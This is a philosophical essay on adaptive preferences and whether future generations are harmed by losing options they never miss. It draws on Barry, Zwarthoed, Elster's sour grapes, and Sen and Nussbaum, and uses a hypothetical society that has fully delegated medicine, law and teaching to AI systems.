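# Adaptive preferences and whether unmissed lost options harm future people

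## The objection that people do not miss what they never had

An adaptive preference is one that a person holds because her options are limited, not because of the merits of what she prefers. A woman who grew up with no school in reach and says she has no wish to read may have one. The idea bears on justice between generations, which concerns what living people owe to people not yet born. Each generation determines much of what its successors can do by deciding which species survive and which crafts and languages still have teachers. People who grow up with fewer options than their predecessors had may adapt their wants to those options and feel no lack. Some writers conclude that the loss of options does not harm them.

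Martin Krieger defended a version of this objection in a 1973 article that asked what is wrong with plastic trees. "My guess is that there is very little wrong with them," he wrote. He argued that society conditions the way people experience nature, so designers could do far more with artificial trees to give most people the feeling of being in it. Mark Sagoff, in *On Preserving the Natural Environment* (1974), granted that Krieger was right about this, but took it as something close to a reductio ad absurdum (a refutation by absurd consequences) of the utilitarian case for preservation. Both could agree that plastic trees will do if satisfied preferences are all that matters, but Sagoff rejected that premise, while Krieger was ready to accept the trees.

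In a 1997 essay on what a sustainable society should sustain, the political philosopher Brian Barry considered one candidate, people's ability to satisfy their wants. He objected by imagining descendants who learn to enjoy walking on astroturf among plastic trees while electronic birds sing above them. He wrote that "we cannot but believe that something horrible would have happened to human beings" who did not miss the real things. A teaching outline of the essay, *Brian Barry, Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, pairs this objection with a second one, that future people might have perverse wants. Barry proposed that we pass on opportunities rather than want-satisfaction.

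Barry counts the fact that these people do not suffer as part of the damage. This is an odd claim, and in this passage he offers it as a conviction he cannot shake, without arguing for it. Krieger's side can answer that people who have walked under real trees hold this conviction, but the people with plastic ones do not share it.

In *Should Future Generations be content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?*, the philosopher Danielle Zwarthoed describes a Plastic Trees World designed to rule out other explanations for the unease. Its inhabitants are at least as well off, materially, as the Western middle and upper classes are now. Earlier generations irreversibly wiped out the plants and animals, perhaps for their own and their descendants' comfort. Artificial soil stabilisers, carbon sinks and synthetic proteins now do what living things used to do. The inhabitants satisfy their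 preferences as fully as they would have in a world with real birds. Someone who compares the two worlds by satisfied preferences alone will find nothing wrong with the plastic one.

The same construction works for skills. Suppose that, some generations from now, AI systems diagnose every illness, draft every law and teach every class in a country we can call the delegating society. They do this at least as well as people ever did and do not break down, so nobody suffers from the lack of a human who could step in. Nobody trains for any of this work. The medical schools closed when applicants stopped coming, and the last person who could diagnose a patient unaided died decades ago. A young woman who wanted to become a diagnostician would find no teacher and no patient willing to let her practise. In surveys, people in this society rate their lives highly, as highly as their great-grandparents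 did.

### The argument

Someone who sees nothing here to regret on these people's behalf can defend the view with five premises.

1. Successors' preferences form around the options left to them.
2. So they will neither want nor feel the lack of closed options.
3. A closed option harms a person only if it leaves a want of hers unsatisfied or makes her feel worse.
4. So closing it does not harm them.
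5. We have no reason, for their sake, to keep open what harms none of them by closing.

It follows that we need not keep even one medical school open for the sake of people in the delegating society. Since (4) follows from (2) and (3), anyone who rejects this conclusion has to dispute the psychology in (1) and (2), the theory of harm in (3), or the link between harm and reasons in (5).

An option is something a person could do, be or have if she chose to, such as becoming a doctor or hearing a warbler. A closed option is one that an earlier generation had, or could have passed on, and that a later generation lacks. A closed option is unmissed when the people who lack it neither regret nor feel its absence. The objection concerns only unmissed options. If people in the delegating society longed to practise medicine, even its defenders would count that as bad for them.

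*Cheap Preferences and Intergenerational Justice* (Zwarthoed, 2015) defines a preference as a judgement that one state of affairs is better than others, together with a desire that it come about. This definition shows how (2) is supposed to follow from (1). A person who has never thought of diagnosing an illness herself has not judged it better than anything, so she has no preference for it that closing off the option could leave unsatisfied.

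The first premise has some evidence in its favor. Its main rival, where nature is concerned, is the biophilia hypothesis, which holds that humans are instinctively attracted to living things. If so, people might want trees whatever world they grew up in. But Zwarthoed reports that the evidence so far gives more support to the contrary idea, that nature provokes fear, and that culture and education shape the taste for natural surroundings. This is evidence against only one supposedly fixed want, and others may be less pliable. A wish to understand one's own illness, for example, may be harder to change than a wish for birdsong. Living people can also shape their successors' wants on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* lists among the peculiarities of the relation between generations that the present one can affect its successors' desires as well as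 their circumstances, while remote successors can do nothing to it in return.

Well-being is whatever makes a person's life go well for her. In her paper on cheap preferences, Zwarthoed takes it to consist in having one's preferences satisfied, though she does not think this is the most plausible moral theory. Premise (3) is slightly broader because it also counts how a person feels. It implies that nothing can make a person's life better or worse without affecting whether her preferences are satisfied or how she feels.

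Even on the preference view, not every want counts equally. Zwarthoed requires that the preferences be the person's true ones, which her words and choices do not always reveal, and that they be rational. She borrows a test of rationality from the philosopher Richard Arneson, which asks what the person would prefer after calm and thorough deliberation, with all the pertinent information and no errors of reasoning. This weakens the objection a little, because a woman in the delegating society who has never thought of practising medicine might well want to after such deliberation. But Zwarthoed favours a "second-best" version of the test, which takes into account the effort, resources and time needed to get information. Where no teacher of medicine survives, finding out what it is like to practise would take an enormous amount of all three, so the second-best test would probably leave the woman's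 preferences roughly unchanged. That is an uncomfortable result for the preference view, because the more thoroughly a generation closes an option, the harder it becomes for anyone to learn that they would have wanted it.

The objection uses a comparative definition of harm, on which an act harms a person only if it leaves that same person worse off than she would otherwise have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the strong person-affecting view. (Large choices also change who is born, so later people may owe their existence to the choice that seems to harm them. This is the non-identity problem, which Zwarthoed sets aside.) The comparison requires a measure of how well off a person is, which premise (3) supplies. Someone could accept the comparative definition but reject that measure.

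Joan lives in the delegating society. If the medical schools had stayed open, she might have become a doctor and loved it, or she might have failed her examinations and regretted it for life. Zwarthoed remarks in a note on the plastic trees that extra options can even lower satisfaction, because whatever one picks, one gives up more. So a defender of the objection can say that closing the schools spared some people a disappointment.

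Premise (3) leaves a gap because it counts only wants that go unsatisfied. The Joan who became a doctor satisfied a strong want that the Joan of the delegating society never formed. If satisfied wants add to a life, the second Joan may have missed out on something even on the preference view, without being frustrated. The defender's best reply is that another want took its place. Zwarthoed illustrates this with a small model of two successive generations. She imagines the complete life plans open to a typical member of each and adds up the satisfaction that each plan would bring. The total is 40 for both. The second generation has lost one of the first generation's plans and gained a new one, and the plans they share bring different amounts of satisfaction in each. On her measure the two generations are equally placed, so the second has no complaint about the lost plan. Describing the delegating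 society cannot establish that the totals would be equal there, so the case has to stipulate that people rate their lives highly.

The words "for their sake" limit the fifth premise to reasons that concern future people. A person may also have reasons to save warblers that concern the warblers, or may think a world without living things is worse even if it is worse for nobody. Zwarthoed leaves such impersonal reasons out of her discussion of the trees, and the objection does not apply to them. It is harder to say whether all the reasons that concern future people are about harm, since one can treat someone unfairly or disrespectfully without leaving her worse off.

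### Losing, never having, and two ways of being content

Joan's great-grandmother was a doctor. The clinic brought in the diagnostic systems when she was fifty, and she missed the work for the rest of her life. Her wants had formed while she had the option, so premise (1) does not show that she was unharmed by losing it. By the objection's own standard, closing the option harmed her. Joan never had the option, so defenders of the objection can admit that closing it harmed the generation that lived through the change but deny that it harmed anyone afterwards. On their view, the harm ends when the people who remember the option die, while the convenience continues.

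Contentment with a closed option also comes in two kinds. Suppose Paul, a colleague of the great-grandmother, drafted statutes for twenty years, found the work tedious and was glad when a machine took it over. His contentment is informed, because he knows the option well and does not want it. Joan's cousin thinks of laws as coming from the system, and it has never occurred to him that a person might write one. He has unaware contentment, meaning that he does not want the option because he does not know of it or cannot picture it. Both men would give the same answer in a survey.

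Most people in the delegating society would fall somewhere between these two. Joan learned at school that doctors were once human, but she has no idea what it was like to be unsure at a bedside and then work out the answer. Because she cannot picture what she does not want, her contentment belongs with her cousin's. Paul's kind of contentment requires some real acquaintance with the option, which people tend not to have once the option is closed.

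Paul's contentment is good evidence that drafting laws was worth little to him, but Joan's is hardly evidence of anything about medicine. The objection, however, does not use contentment as evidence. Under premise (3), all that matters is whether a person has an unsatisfied want or a bad feeling, not where their contentment came from, so there is no relevant difference between Paul and Joan. A reader who thinks that they differ, and that the difference matters to whether the closing harmed them, has begun to doubt premise (3).

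### Why the objection is hard to shake off

The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1991 that we are obliged to leave behind "a general capacity to create well-being", not any particular thing or natural resource. Zwarthoed cites this as an endorsement of the preference measure. The view is attractive because it allows substitution. A generation may use up a forest if it leaves laboratories that serve its successors equally well. Zwarthoed gives the example of a future in which people have no golden-cheeked warblers but do have a vaccine against colds, paid for with what their ancestors did not spend on the birds. Such people do not obviously have fewer or worse options than we do. By Solow's standard, the delegating society may have inherited more than any society before it.

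Solow's formula does not define well-being. Someone who thinks that exercising a difficult skill is part of living well could accept the formula and still criticize the delegating society. The formula supports the objection only if well-being means satisfied preferences. People who judge futures by that standard find the objection very hard to resist, because they already accept that what a person wants does not matter as long as she gets it.

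Two other considerations support the objection. Barry thought it presumptuous and unfair for us to fix a conception of the good life for people who will have their own, and a defender of plastic trees can use this point against Barry's own horror at such trees. The alternative is also burdensome. Zwarthoed, who defends living trees, concedes that it would be unreasonable to make each generation secure every way of life that anyone ever valued, so she does not require preserving the projects of bird-watchers and animists. Any workable view must let some options close, and letting go of those nobody will miss is at least a rule people could follow.

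The objection could let the present generation use up whatever resources it liked, a conclusion most people do not want to accept. If well-being is satisfied preferences, and people whose wants take few resources to satisfy can be as well off as people whose wants take many, then the present generation may teach children to want only what will be easy to supply, and may even have a duty to do so. Zwarthoed examines this argument at length and thinks that the preference view can avoid its conclusion. She argues that teaching children such wants is compatible with teaching them to think for themselves, and that in most circumstances children who can do so have better prospects of living well. But people who think for themselves may revise the wants they grew up with, so the present generation must save enough for them to act on their new wants.

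Her argument about resources also applies to skills. If the delegating society teaches its pupils to question what they want, some may come to want to practise medicine, and premise (2) fails for those pupils. Even on the preference view, their predecessors would then have had a reason to leave them the means to start a medical school.

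## Elster's sour grapes and whether they describe people born into a narrow world

On the preference view, Joan's contentment counts the same however she came by it. The social theorist Jon Elster thought its history matters. In *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982), he asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just arrangement when the process that forms those wants may have ruled out some choices in advance. His example is the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A utilitarian, who judges an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants, must conclude that the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, because he does not want them. But the fox thinks them sour only because he is convinced he will never get them, so Elster concluded that his preference is a poor justification for leaving him without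 grapes.

Elster called this process adaptive preference formation. A slightly different version of the argument became the third chapter of his *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book about how wants and beliefs go wrong. Mongin's *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (1991) explains the book's central distinction. Economists usually work with what Elster called a thin theory of rationality, which requires only consistency. On a broad theory, we can also ask whether a particular belief or desire is itself rational. A fox could consistently rank raspberries above strawberries and both above grapes, so Elster needed the broad theory to criticize the fox's preferences.

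### How the fox's wants change

Wanting many things one cannot have is hard to live with, and Elster thought people often escape the tension without deciding to. He compared the process to reducing cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding conflicting attitudes. In Elster's phrase, it takes place "behind my back". A drive changes what the person wants, and she may not notice either the drive or the change.

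A person who understands why she is frustrated may also deliberately try to strengthen her desire for what she can have, as Stoic and Buddhist philosophers recommend. Elster called this character planning and thought that it could make people better off without making them less autonomous. He illustrated the difference with a man in a less than perfect marriage, who can dwell on the defects of the women who turned him down or cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him. A planner tries to value what is within reach, whereas people moved by the drive usually run down what they cannot have, and tend to overdo it until they want less than they could get. Even so, Elster thought that in general one could tell the two apart only by looking at how the wants formed.

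Manipulation differs from both because someone else causes the change in a person's wants. The political theorist Steven Lukes had argued that the supreme exercise of power is to give people the wants one would like them to have. Elster granted that contented subjects are convenient for their rulers, but he denied that this explains why they are contented. The subjects would find constant frustration intolerable, and that is enough to explain why they adapt. Following the historian Paul Veyne's work on classical antiquity, he also doubted that rulers could produce such attitudes deliberately.

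In precommitment, a person limits her own options because of what she already wants. A couple may marry partly so that neither of them can leave on a whim. They wanted to stay together before they accepted the limit, whereas the fox stopped wanting the grapes after he found he couldn't reach them. Elster added that a limit people choose may later start to shape the preference that led them to choose it, so a couple who began by precommitting could end up like the fox.

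Learning from experience can look like adaptation. A farm labourer who moves to the city may come to prefer city life because he has found out what it is like, or merely because he has got used to it. Elster distinguished the two by asking whether the labourer's liking for the country would return simply because he lived there again. If so, he had adapted to the city, and if not, he had probably learned something. The test is imperfect because an addict's wants may also outlast a return to the old circumstances, and Elster discusses addiction as a separate phenomenon in his 1983 book.

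Elster thought that utilitarians could account for learning. They can give more weight to the preferences of people who have tried both lives, and a society could let its members try unfamiliar options without committing themselves. But he thought that people who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would have "less substance as persons", even though they would make a better-informed choice between town and country.

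Wishful thinking changes what a person believes about her situation, while adaptation changes how much she values it. A man who fails to win a promotion may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is wishful thinking, or that the top job is not worth having, which is sour grapes. The philosopher Richard Holton points out in his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* that the fox is an awkward example of adaptation, since "sour" is a claim about the grapes. A fox who simply stopped wanting the grapes would make no mistake about them, but his preference would still have adapted. Likewise, Joan's preferences could have adapted without her believing anything false about medicine.

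### Two charges against utilitarianism

Elster developed his case by asking whether the Industrial Revolution was good for the people of Britain. He supposed that industry raised their incomes but raised their wants even faster, leaving them more frustrated than before. They would have chosen the old life when they had their old wants, but once their wants changed they preferred the new life and would have liked still more of it.

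Elster's first charge is that utilitarians who use only people's rankings of the alternatives, without measuring satisfaction, cannot recommend either state. The old life is better according to the old preferences, the new life is better according to the new ones, and these utilitarians have no other basis for comparison. Holton gives the extreme version of the charge. If people's preferences adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, so the theory could not help us choose what to do.

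Other utilitarians think that we can measure satisfaction and add it up across people. They can conclude that the old life was better, because people were more satisfied with it. Elster's second charge is that this conclusion is unacceptable, because a gain in autonomy, roughly the extent to which a person's wants are her own, must sometimes outweigh a loss in satisfaction. We do not want to solve social problems "by issuing vast doses of tranquillisers", he wrote, and we should not want people to tranquillise themselves by adapting either. Holton again uses the fox as an example, arguing that he would have done better if we had given him the grapes, however good he is at doing without them.

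Elster admitted a gap in the argument about industry. Some of the frustration might have come from unrealistic hopes of getting ahead, and a utilitarian could discount frustration based on an irrational belief. He replied that people who know their chances are modest may still be acutely dissatisfied, but he said he was not fully confident in this reply.

### Why adapting might be bad

A contented fox and a successful Stoic both have what they want, so if only the fox's satisfaction is suspect, something else must distinguish them. Elster proposed autonomy, since the Stoic deliberately shaped her wants and the fox did not. He acknowledged that he could give no criterion for autonomous wants, but he offered a partial test. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it, and knows that she is free not to do it, then necessity cannot have shaped her want.

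Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster's account is circular. Elster's 1983 book treats autonomy as "a mere residual", meaning whatever is left once we discard the desires that faulty mechanisms produced, but we have to know what autonomy is before we can tell which mechanisms are faulty. Elster therefore cannot explain why it is bad to adapt, or why character planning is any better, since planners and the fox in the fable both change their wants because of what they believe they cannot have.

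Colburn finds three ways of distinguishing adaptation from deliberate character planning in Elster's work. Elster sometimes calls adaptation a purely causal process. But planners are subject to the laws of physics too, so their preferences also have causes. Elsewhere Elster stresses that the fox is unaware that his preferences are changing. Colburn answers that most preferences form unconsciously. People rarely have to cultivate a desire for food or sleep, and it would be odd to think them less autonomous for that.

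Elster also says that drives shape adapted preferences, while a planner acts on a preference about her own preferences. This fits an influential theory of autonomy that Gerald Dworkin developed from Harry Frankfurt's work. On that theory, a person is autonomous if she can reflect on her wants and accept or change them in light of higher-order ones. Colburn questions where the higher-order wants come from, using a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman raised to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be free of such disobedient wants. If she suppresses her reluctance for that reason, she counts as a planner by Elster's definition. Yet her wish to be obedient may itself be an adaptation to a society with little room for independent women.

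Colburn thinks autonomy consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. He argues that a person does not decide for herself if the explanation for her preference is covert, meaning necessarily hidden, because it would stop being the explanation if she knew of it. He takes an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames advertising ice cream during a film. Viewers then want ice cream and suppose that they want it for its taste. If they learn about the frames, they have to find another reason for wanting ice cream or regard the desire as an intrusion. Similarly, the fox cannot go on thinking that the grapes are sour while knowing that he thinks so only because they are out of reach. A character planner, by contrast, can know exactly why her wants changed and still keep them. Colburn concedes that this argument will not persuade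 someone who understands autonomy differently or does not think it important.

Luc Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that the fault in sour grapes lies in the preferences themselves, which are incoherent, while a character planner ends up with coherent ones. In Colburn's account of the argument, people with sour grapes change their view of a particular thing without reasoning about things of that kind. The fox still likes sweet fruit and grapes in general, so his contempt for this bunch conflicts with his other preferences. A planner revises her reasons as well. Colburn sets this proposal aside because he agrees with David Zimmerman that Bovens concentrates on the content of the preferences and so misses some kinds of adaptation. Zimmerman (2003), in *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building*, also doubts that deliberate change is always innocent, since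 a person may set out to resign herself to oppression and lose some autonomy by doing so.

Other philosophers think Elster was too hard on adaptation. Sandven (1999), in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality*, argues that people can adjust their desires to what is possible and still be autonomous and rational. Donald Bruckner goes further, holding that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it, however she acquired it. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, discusses this test with some sympathy and gives an example in its favour. Amy's parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent and forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child. As an adult she is free of them and loves the game. Stopping her from playing would harm her, whatever first made her love it.

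Breakey adds that much everyday adaptation is neither blind nor fully planned. Someone who burns old photographs after a love affair, or tells himself to make the best of things, has some idea that he is changing what he wants. Breakey sees no reason why only the Stoic's years of discipline should count towards autonomy.

### People who never wanted the grapes

Suppose that Ruth, another colleague of Joan's great-grandmother, hated losing her patients to the diagnostic systems. Within a few years she was telling everyone that diagnosis had always been guesswork and that she was glad to be rid of it. But if the clinic had offered her patients back, she would have accepted immediately. Elster's analysis applies directly to Ruth, and her case shows that the objection has a strange implication. If only wants and feelings count, the closing harmed the great-grandmother for life, but the harm to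 Ruth ended once she had convinced herself she was glad.

Joan never wanted to practise medicine, so there was no tension for a drive to relieve. This weakens the comparison with the fox, who would have been better off with the grapes. Breakey suggests that in many of Elster's cases the original desire survives beneath the scorn, which is why people drop the scorn so easily once they can have the thing. If he is right, a preference theorist can explain what is wrong with Ruth's situation without mentioning autonomy, because Ruth has an unsatisfied want that she hides from herself. The fable would then not refute premise (3). Joan, however, has no hidden want, so this explanation does not apply to her.

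One could therefore hold that Elster's analysis does not apply to successors. The mechanism he described supports this view, but his examples do not. He treated people in pre-industrial Britain as having adaptive preferences that industrialization freed them from, yet most of them had known no other life. He did not suggest that they had once wanted something else and given it up. The subjects of ancient rulers often grew up in subjection too, although they could see how their rulers lived.

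Perhaps the frustration that people adapt to avoid depends on glimpsing what others have. *The American Soldier*, a study of the US army in the Second World War, found that soldiers in branches with good chances of promotion were more frustrated about promotion than soldiers in branches with poor ones. One explanation Elster considers is that frequent promotions released soldiers from sour grapes, because they saw others rise and began to want promotion for themselves. Nobody in the delegating society becomes a doctor. If a glimpse of the option starts the process, we should expect sour grapes where an option is open to some people and closed to others, and much less where it is closed to everybody.

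If the analysis does not apply to Joan, neither does the charge that utilitarians should not settle for satisfying adapted wants. But the charge that they would have no guidance does not depend on the fox's history. It requires only that wants adapt, and premise (1) of the objection already says that successors' wants form around the options left to them. If that is true without limit, the argument that closing the medical schools harms nobody in later generations applies equally to the loss of concert halls, mountain paths and, given enough time, friendship. Elster required that a tie between alternatives reflect something about the alternatives, and not merely the way we constructed the theory. A tie between all possible futures in which people are cheerful seems to fail that requirement.

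A defender of the objection can accept the tie or say that some wants do not adapt. The second answer is more sensible, since people would probably still want company in a world where it was hard to find. But it makes the objection less general. The defender then has to show, for each option, that the want for it adapts, and the fact that people would grow up without the option is not enough to show this.

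Joan fits the broad definition of an adaptive preference, one explained by a person's limits rather than by the merits of the options, better than she fits the fox's mechanism. She has no wish to diagnose patients because she grew up where nobody did. But on this definition, almost everybody's preferences are adaptive. Few people today regret that they cannot become court falconers, mainly because they grew up without falconers around them. If that discredits their contentment, it discredits most contentment, including that of the generation that had medical schools.

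Elster's tests do not narrow the definition much. He suggested that a person's wants are less likely to be adaptive if she has many options and wants many things beyond them. Joan may have plenty to do outside medicine and law, and she may long for things that nobody can do yet, so by this test her wants are fairly unlikely to be adaptive. He also proposed that a change in someone's options should never reverse her ranking of two things. He imagined someone who, while free, would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard there, but once inside prefers being a guard even to being free. We cannot apply this test to Joan because we would need to know how she ranked medicine against other careers when she could have trained for it, and she never could.

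Elster's comparison between learning and getting used to things is more helpful. If a university reopened a medical school and Joan enrolled, she might come to love the work and still want to do it after the school closed again. By Elster's criterion, she would then have learned something, and her earlier indifference would have been ignorance. If her interest vanished along with the school, her wants would seem to follow her circumstances. The first outcome seems more likely for a skill that takes years to acquire, though this is a guess. If it is right, Joan's contentment has a different fault from Ruth's, because Joan lacks the experience to form the want, while Ruth distorted a want she had.

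A preference theorist who counts informed preferences can say that the closing harmed Joan, because she would have wanted to practise if she had known what it was like. This theorist must reject premise (3) as stated, since it counts only the wants a person actually has. Zwarthoed's second-best test, which allows for the cost of finding out, would largely block this argument. Elster's remedy of letting people try things without committing themselves requires that somebody has kept those things available.

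By Colburn's test, Joan's indifference to medicine is no threat to her autonomy. She knows that there are no doctors to learn from, and she can recognize that this is why she never thought of becoming one and still not want to, so the explanation is not covert. Her cousin has never wondered why he does not want to draft laws, but he could find out, and he might well not care when he did. Colburn required the explanation to be necessarily covert so that his test would not condemn ordinary hunger and sleepiness, and this requirement also clears most people who simply grew up without an option. It does not clear Ruth, and it may not clear her grandchildren if they look down on medicine because she told them that it was guesswork. Their opinion may be the nearest thing to inherited sour grapes, since a grandchild who learned that Ruth's opinion was sour grapes would have to find another reason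 for his own or give it up.

Joan's case also looks different if we ask, as Bovens does, whether her preferences fit together. Suppose she enjoys difficult puzzles, likes looking after people and wants to understand what goes wrong in her own body. These general reasons favour medicine, and only the lack of an opportunity has kept her from noticing. She is not incoherent in the way the fox is, because she has never ranked medicine low. But in a sense she would lose something by her own standards, and a defender who relies on premise (2) would have to explain why her general wants do not already amount to wanting what medicine offers. A successor without such general wants has coherent preferences, so a critic would have to find some other fault in them.

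Joan passes Bruckner's test easily. If she examined her liking for the diagnostic systems, she would endorse it, because they are quick and as good as any doctor ever was. But the objection is about a preference Joan lacks, and Bruckner's test covers only the preferences a person has. Joan can be right to enjoy her life even if the closing of the schools deprived her of something. Similarly, we can respect Amy's love of tennis and still think that her parents treated her badly, though the comparison is imperfect because Amy suffered as a child and Joan did not.

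A critic may still insist that the limit alone taints Joan's preferences. Which premise would then be false depends on how Elster understood welfare, and he was inconsistent. In a footnote he says that adaptive preferences detract from welfare. If so, satisfying Joan's adapted wants does less for her than satisfying autonomous wants would, and premise (3) is false. But in the main argument he treats welfare and autonomy as separate goods, so people can gain one while losing the other. On that view, the closing may leave Joan's welfare unchanged but reduce her autonomy, which would be a reason, for her sake, to have kept the schools open. Premise (3) could then be true of harm to welfare, but premise (5), which excludes such reasons, would be false. Either way, the critic needs an account of autonomy on which Joan has lost some, and Colburn's is not such an account.

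Some readers will think Joan's wants are suspect only if somebody shaped them. If the education ministry in the delegating society, worried by pupils who ask for medical training, wrote lessons describing human doctors as butchers, Elster would call this manipulation rather than sour grapes, but he thought one could condemn it out of hand on grounds of autonomy. Colburn would agree, because a pupil who found out what the lessons were for would need some other reason to believe them.

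This gives the ministry a reason not to lie, but not a reason to keep the schools open, since it could close them and tell the truth. So the manipulation is wrong, but its wrongness does not by itself refute any premise of the objection. The need for manipulation does cast doubt on premise (1), however. If the ministry needs the lessons because pupils keep asking to become doctors, then the pupils' wants have not formed around the options left to them, and without the lessons some would miss the option of becoming doctors.

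In the delegating society as first described, nobody wrote such lessons, and the medical schools closed because applicants stopped coming. Even if private firms ran the diagnostic systems and profited because the public did not want doctors, it would not follow that the firms produced that attitude. As Elster argues about rulers, the fact that a preference is convenient for someone does not explain how people came to hold it. A critic would have to find the advertisements or school materials that produced it. He might find only teachers who stopped mentioning medicine as a career because it no longer was one. Those teachers shaped what their pupils wanted, and could have foreseen that they would, but they were not trying to keep anybody content.

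## Nussbaum and Sen on contentment as a poor guide to what people are owed

In 1944, a year after the great Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health asked people near Calcutta how healthy they were. Among the widowers, 45.6 per cent rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows, although Indian widows tended to be especially badly off in health and nutrition. The economist Amartya Sen used the survey to argue that satisfaction is a bad measure of how people are doing. People who quietly accept a bad fate report little dissatisfaction, and a utilitarian who adds up their answers "gives sanctity to that distortion". The philosopher Martha Nussbaum discusses the same figures in *Women and Human Development* and adds that the distortion can also run the other way, because people used to being looked after may complain unusually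 loudly after losing the person who cared for them. The survey doesn't show whether the widows wanted less or had merely learned not to complain, but either would make their answers a poor guide to their health.

Sen thought that people in lasting hardship cut their wants down to what looks feasible and take pleasure in small mercies, because they could hardly carry on if they grieved over everything they lacked. The economist Mozaffar Qizilbash has observed that Sen's people therefore adapt in order to survive, whereas Elster's fox can live without grapes. Scaling down their wants may be the wisest thing they can do, so we need not call them irrational. But an observer is mistaken to treat their contentment as a reason to leave them as they are.

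Sen explains adaptation as a way to survive hardship, which does not fit Joan because she has no hardship to survive. But his argument does not depend on that explanation. If people can stay just as content while their health gets worse, then contentment does not measure health.

### The women Nussbaum met

Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the beatings were bad but that women had to put up with such things, and she had no idea that he was violating her rights. She eventually left him, changed her life with a loan from SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women, and now helps other battered women report their husbands to the police. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. She did not protest, because she took this to be the way things were.

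In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with women who were severely malnourished and whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government information campaign reached them, they did not think they were malnourished or that their conditions were unhealthy, and they were not angry, because they knew of no other way to live. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. They also kept flies off their food and washed more often. When she asked what had changed most, they answered, almost in unison, that they were cleaner now.

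The campaign made these women more discontented. Premise (3) of the objection counts only unsatisfied wants and bad feelings as harms, so it implies that the campaign harmed them in at least one respect, and harmed them most if the government ignored their demands. Nussbaum counts it as progress when people realize they have a right to better treatment, even if nobody is providing it yet. Most readers will probably agree with her about clean water, and anyone who does has a reason to doubt premise (3) that has nothing to do with future people.

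Nussbaum reads Elster as requiring that a person first want something and then give it up. Sen's cases include lifelong habituation, which matters to Nussbaum because most of the interesting cases among women involve people who grew up without something and had no information about any alternative. The women in Andhra Pradesh had not talked themselves out of wanting clean water, so Elster's mechanism does not apply to them or to Joan.

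Nussbaum also thinks that Elster condemned too much. Children who want to fly like birds give up the wish when they learn that they can't, and are probably better off for it. Nussbaum herself gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world. They resemble the fox, and nobody needs to rescue them. The feudal subjects whom Elster also discussed are different because they had given up, or never formed, desires for "things people as people have a right to have". She argues that we can't pick out the bad cases without an account of what those things are.

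On this view, we have to ask whether Joan is owed the chance to practise medicine, and we no longer need to find out how she came not to want it. If she is owed it, as she is owed clean water, her indifference does not excuse those who closed the schools, but if it is more like falconry or a career at the opera, her indifference is harmless.

### Between counting every preference and ignoring them

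Nussbaum places her view between two others. Under the first, which she calls subjective welfarism, all existing preferences count equally, and society should choose by adding them up. This respects people's own choices, but it implies that Jayamma's wages should stay as they are because she accepts them. Under the second, which she calls platonism, what people want is irrelevant to what is good for them. This allows us to condemn Jayamma's wages, but it gives us no reason to care that the women in Andhra Pradesh like their new life and would not go back.

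Few economists take every preference at face value. John Harsanyi counted only a person's true preferences, those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Nussbaum asks what that state of mind is. Vasanti was frightened of her husband, and Jayamma was used to thinking that women should have less. To correct their preferences, we would have to remove the fear and give both women a sense of their own worth, which relies on an idea of how people should live. SEWA shows its members videos of poor women working as health workers, and viewers come away thinking that they could do the same. Videos can also teach women to hide at home all day, and Nussbaum thinks we count only the first change as a correction because we already value self-respect.

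Nussbaum's argument is less damaging to a preference theory in the delegating society. Nobody there has frightened Joan or taught her that medicine is not for people like her, so to work out what she would prefer, Harsanyi would mainly have to add the facts she lacks. As we saw, though, those facts are now almost out of reach.

Nussbaum defends her list of what people are owed mainly with an argument about human dignity, and uses people's desires as secondary support. Women who learn to read, escape violence or gain political rights do not want to go back. She writes that "none of these stories could plausibly be told in reverse". She is applying Elster's test for learning to whole groups. Some women do return to veiling, but she argues that they rarely want to take the choice away from others. Hamida Khala, a Pakistani woman who regretted giving up the veil, fiercely opposed a campaign to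 make it compulsory.

Nussbaum admits that if the vast majority of people, over a long period, did not want the things on her list, we would lose one important political reason for securing them, though we might still have others. Defenders of plastic trees could build on this admission, since after a few contented centuries the vast majority might no longer want those things. She replies that wants are only partly adaptive. Culture can weaken people's desires for food, health, security and the use of reason, but can't remove them, and regimes that frustrate them tend to be unstable. This reply works well against a society that starves people. In the delegating society, where everyone is fed and healthy, only the desire to use one's reason could cause instability, and people might satisfy it with chess.

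### A list and a threshold

Sen and Nussbaum both propose to judge how people are doing by their capabilities, the real freedoms they have to do or be things they have reason to value. Nussbaum's *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* lists ten. She argues that a society that does not secure all ten for every citizen, up to some threshold, is not fully just, however rich it is. It may not make up for neglecting one by providing more of another. Some, such as life and bodily health, would be safe in the delegating society. The following three are more vulnerable in a narrower world.

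- Practical reason is being able "to form a conception of the good" and to reflect critically on the planning of one's life.
- Control over one's environment has a political side, being able to participate effectively in the political choices that govern one's life, and a material side, which includes property rights and being able to work "as a human being", using practical reason and recognizing other workers as fellows.
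- Other species is the ability to live alongside animals, plants and the rest of nature, and to care about them.

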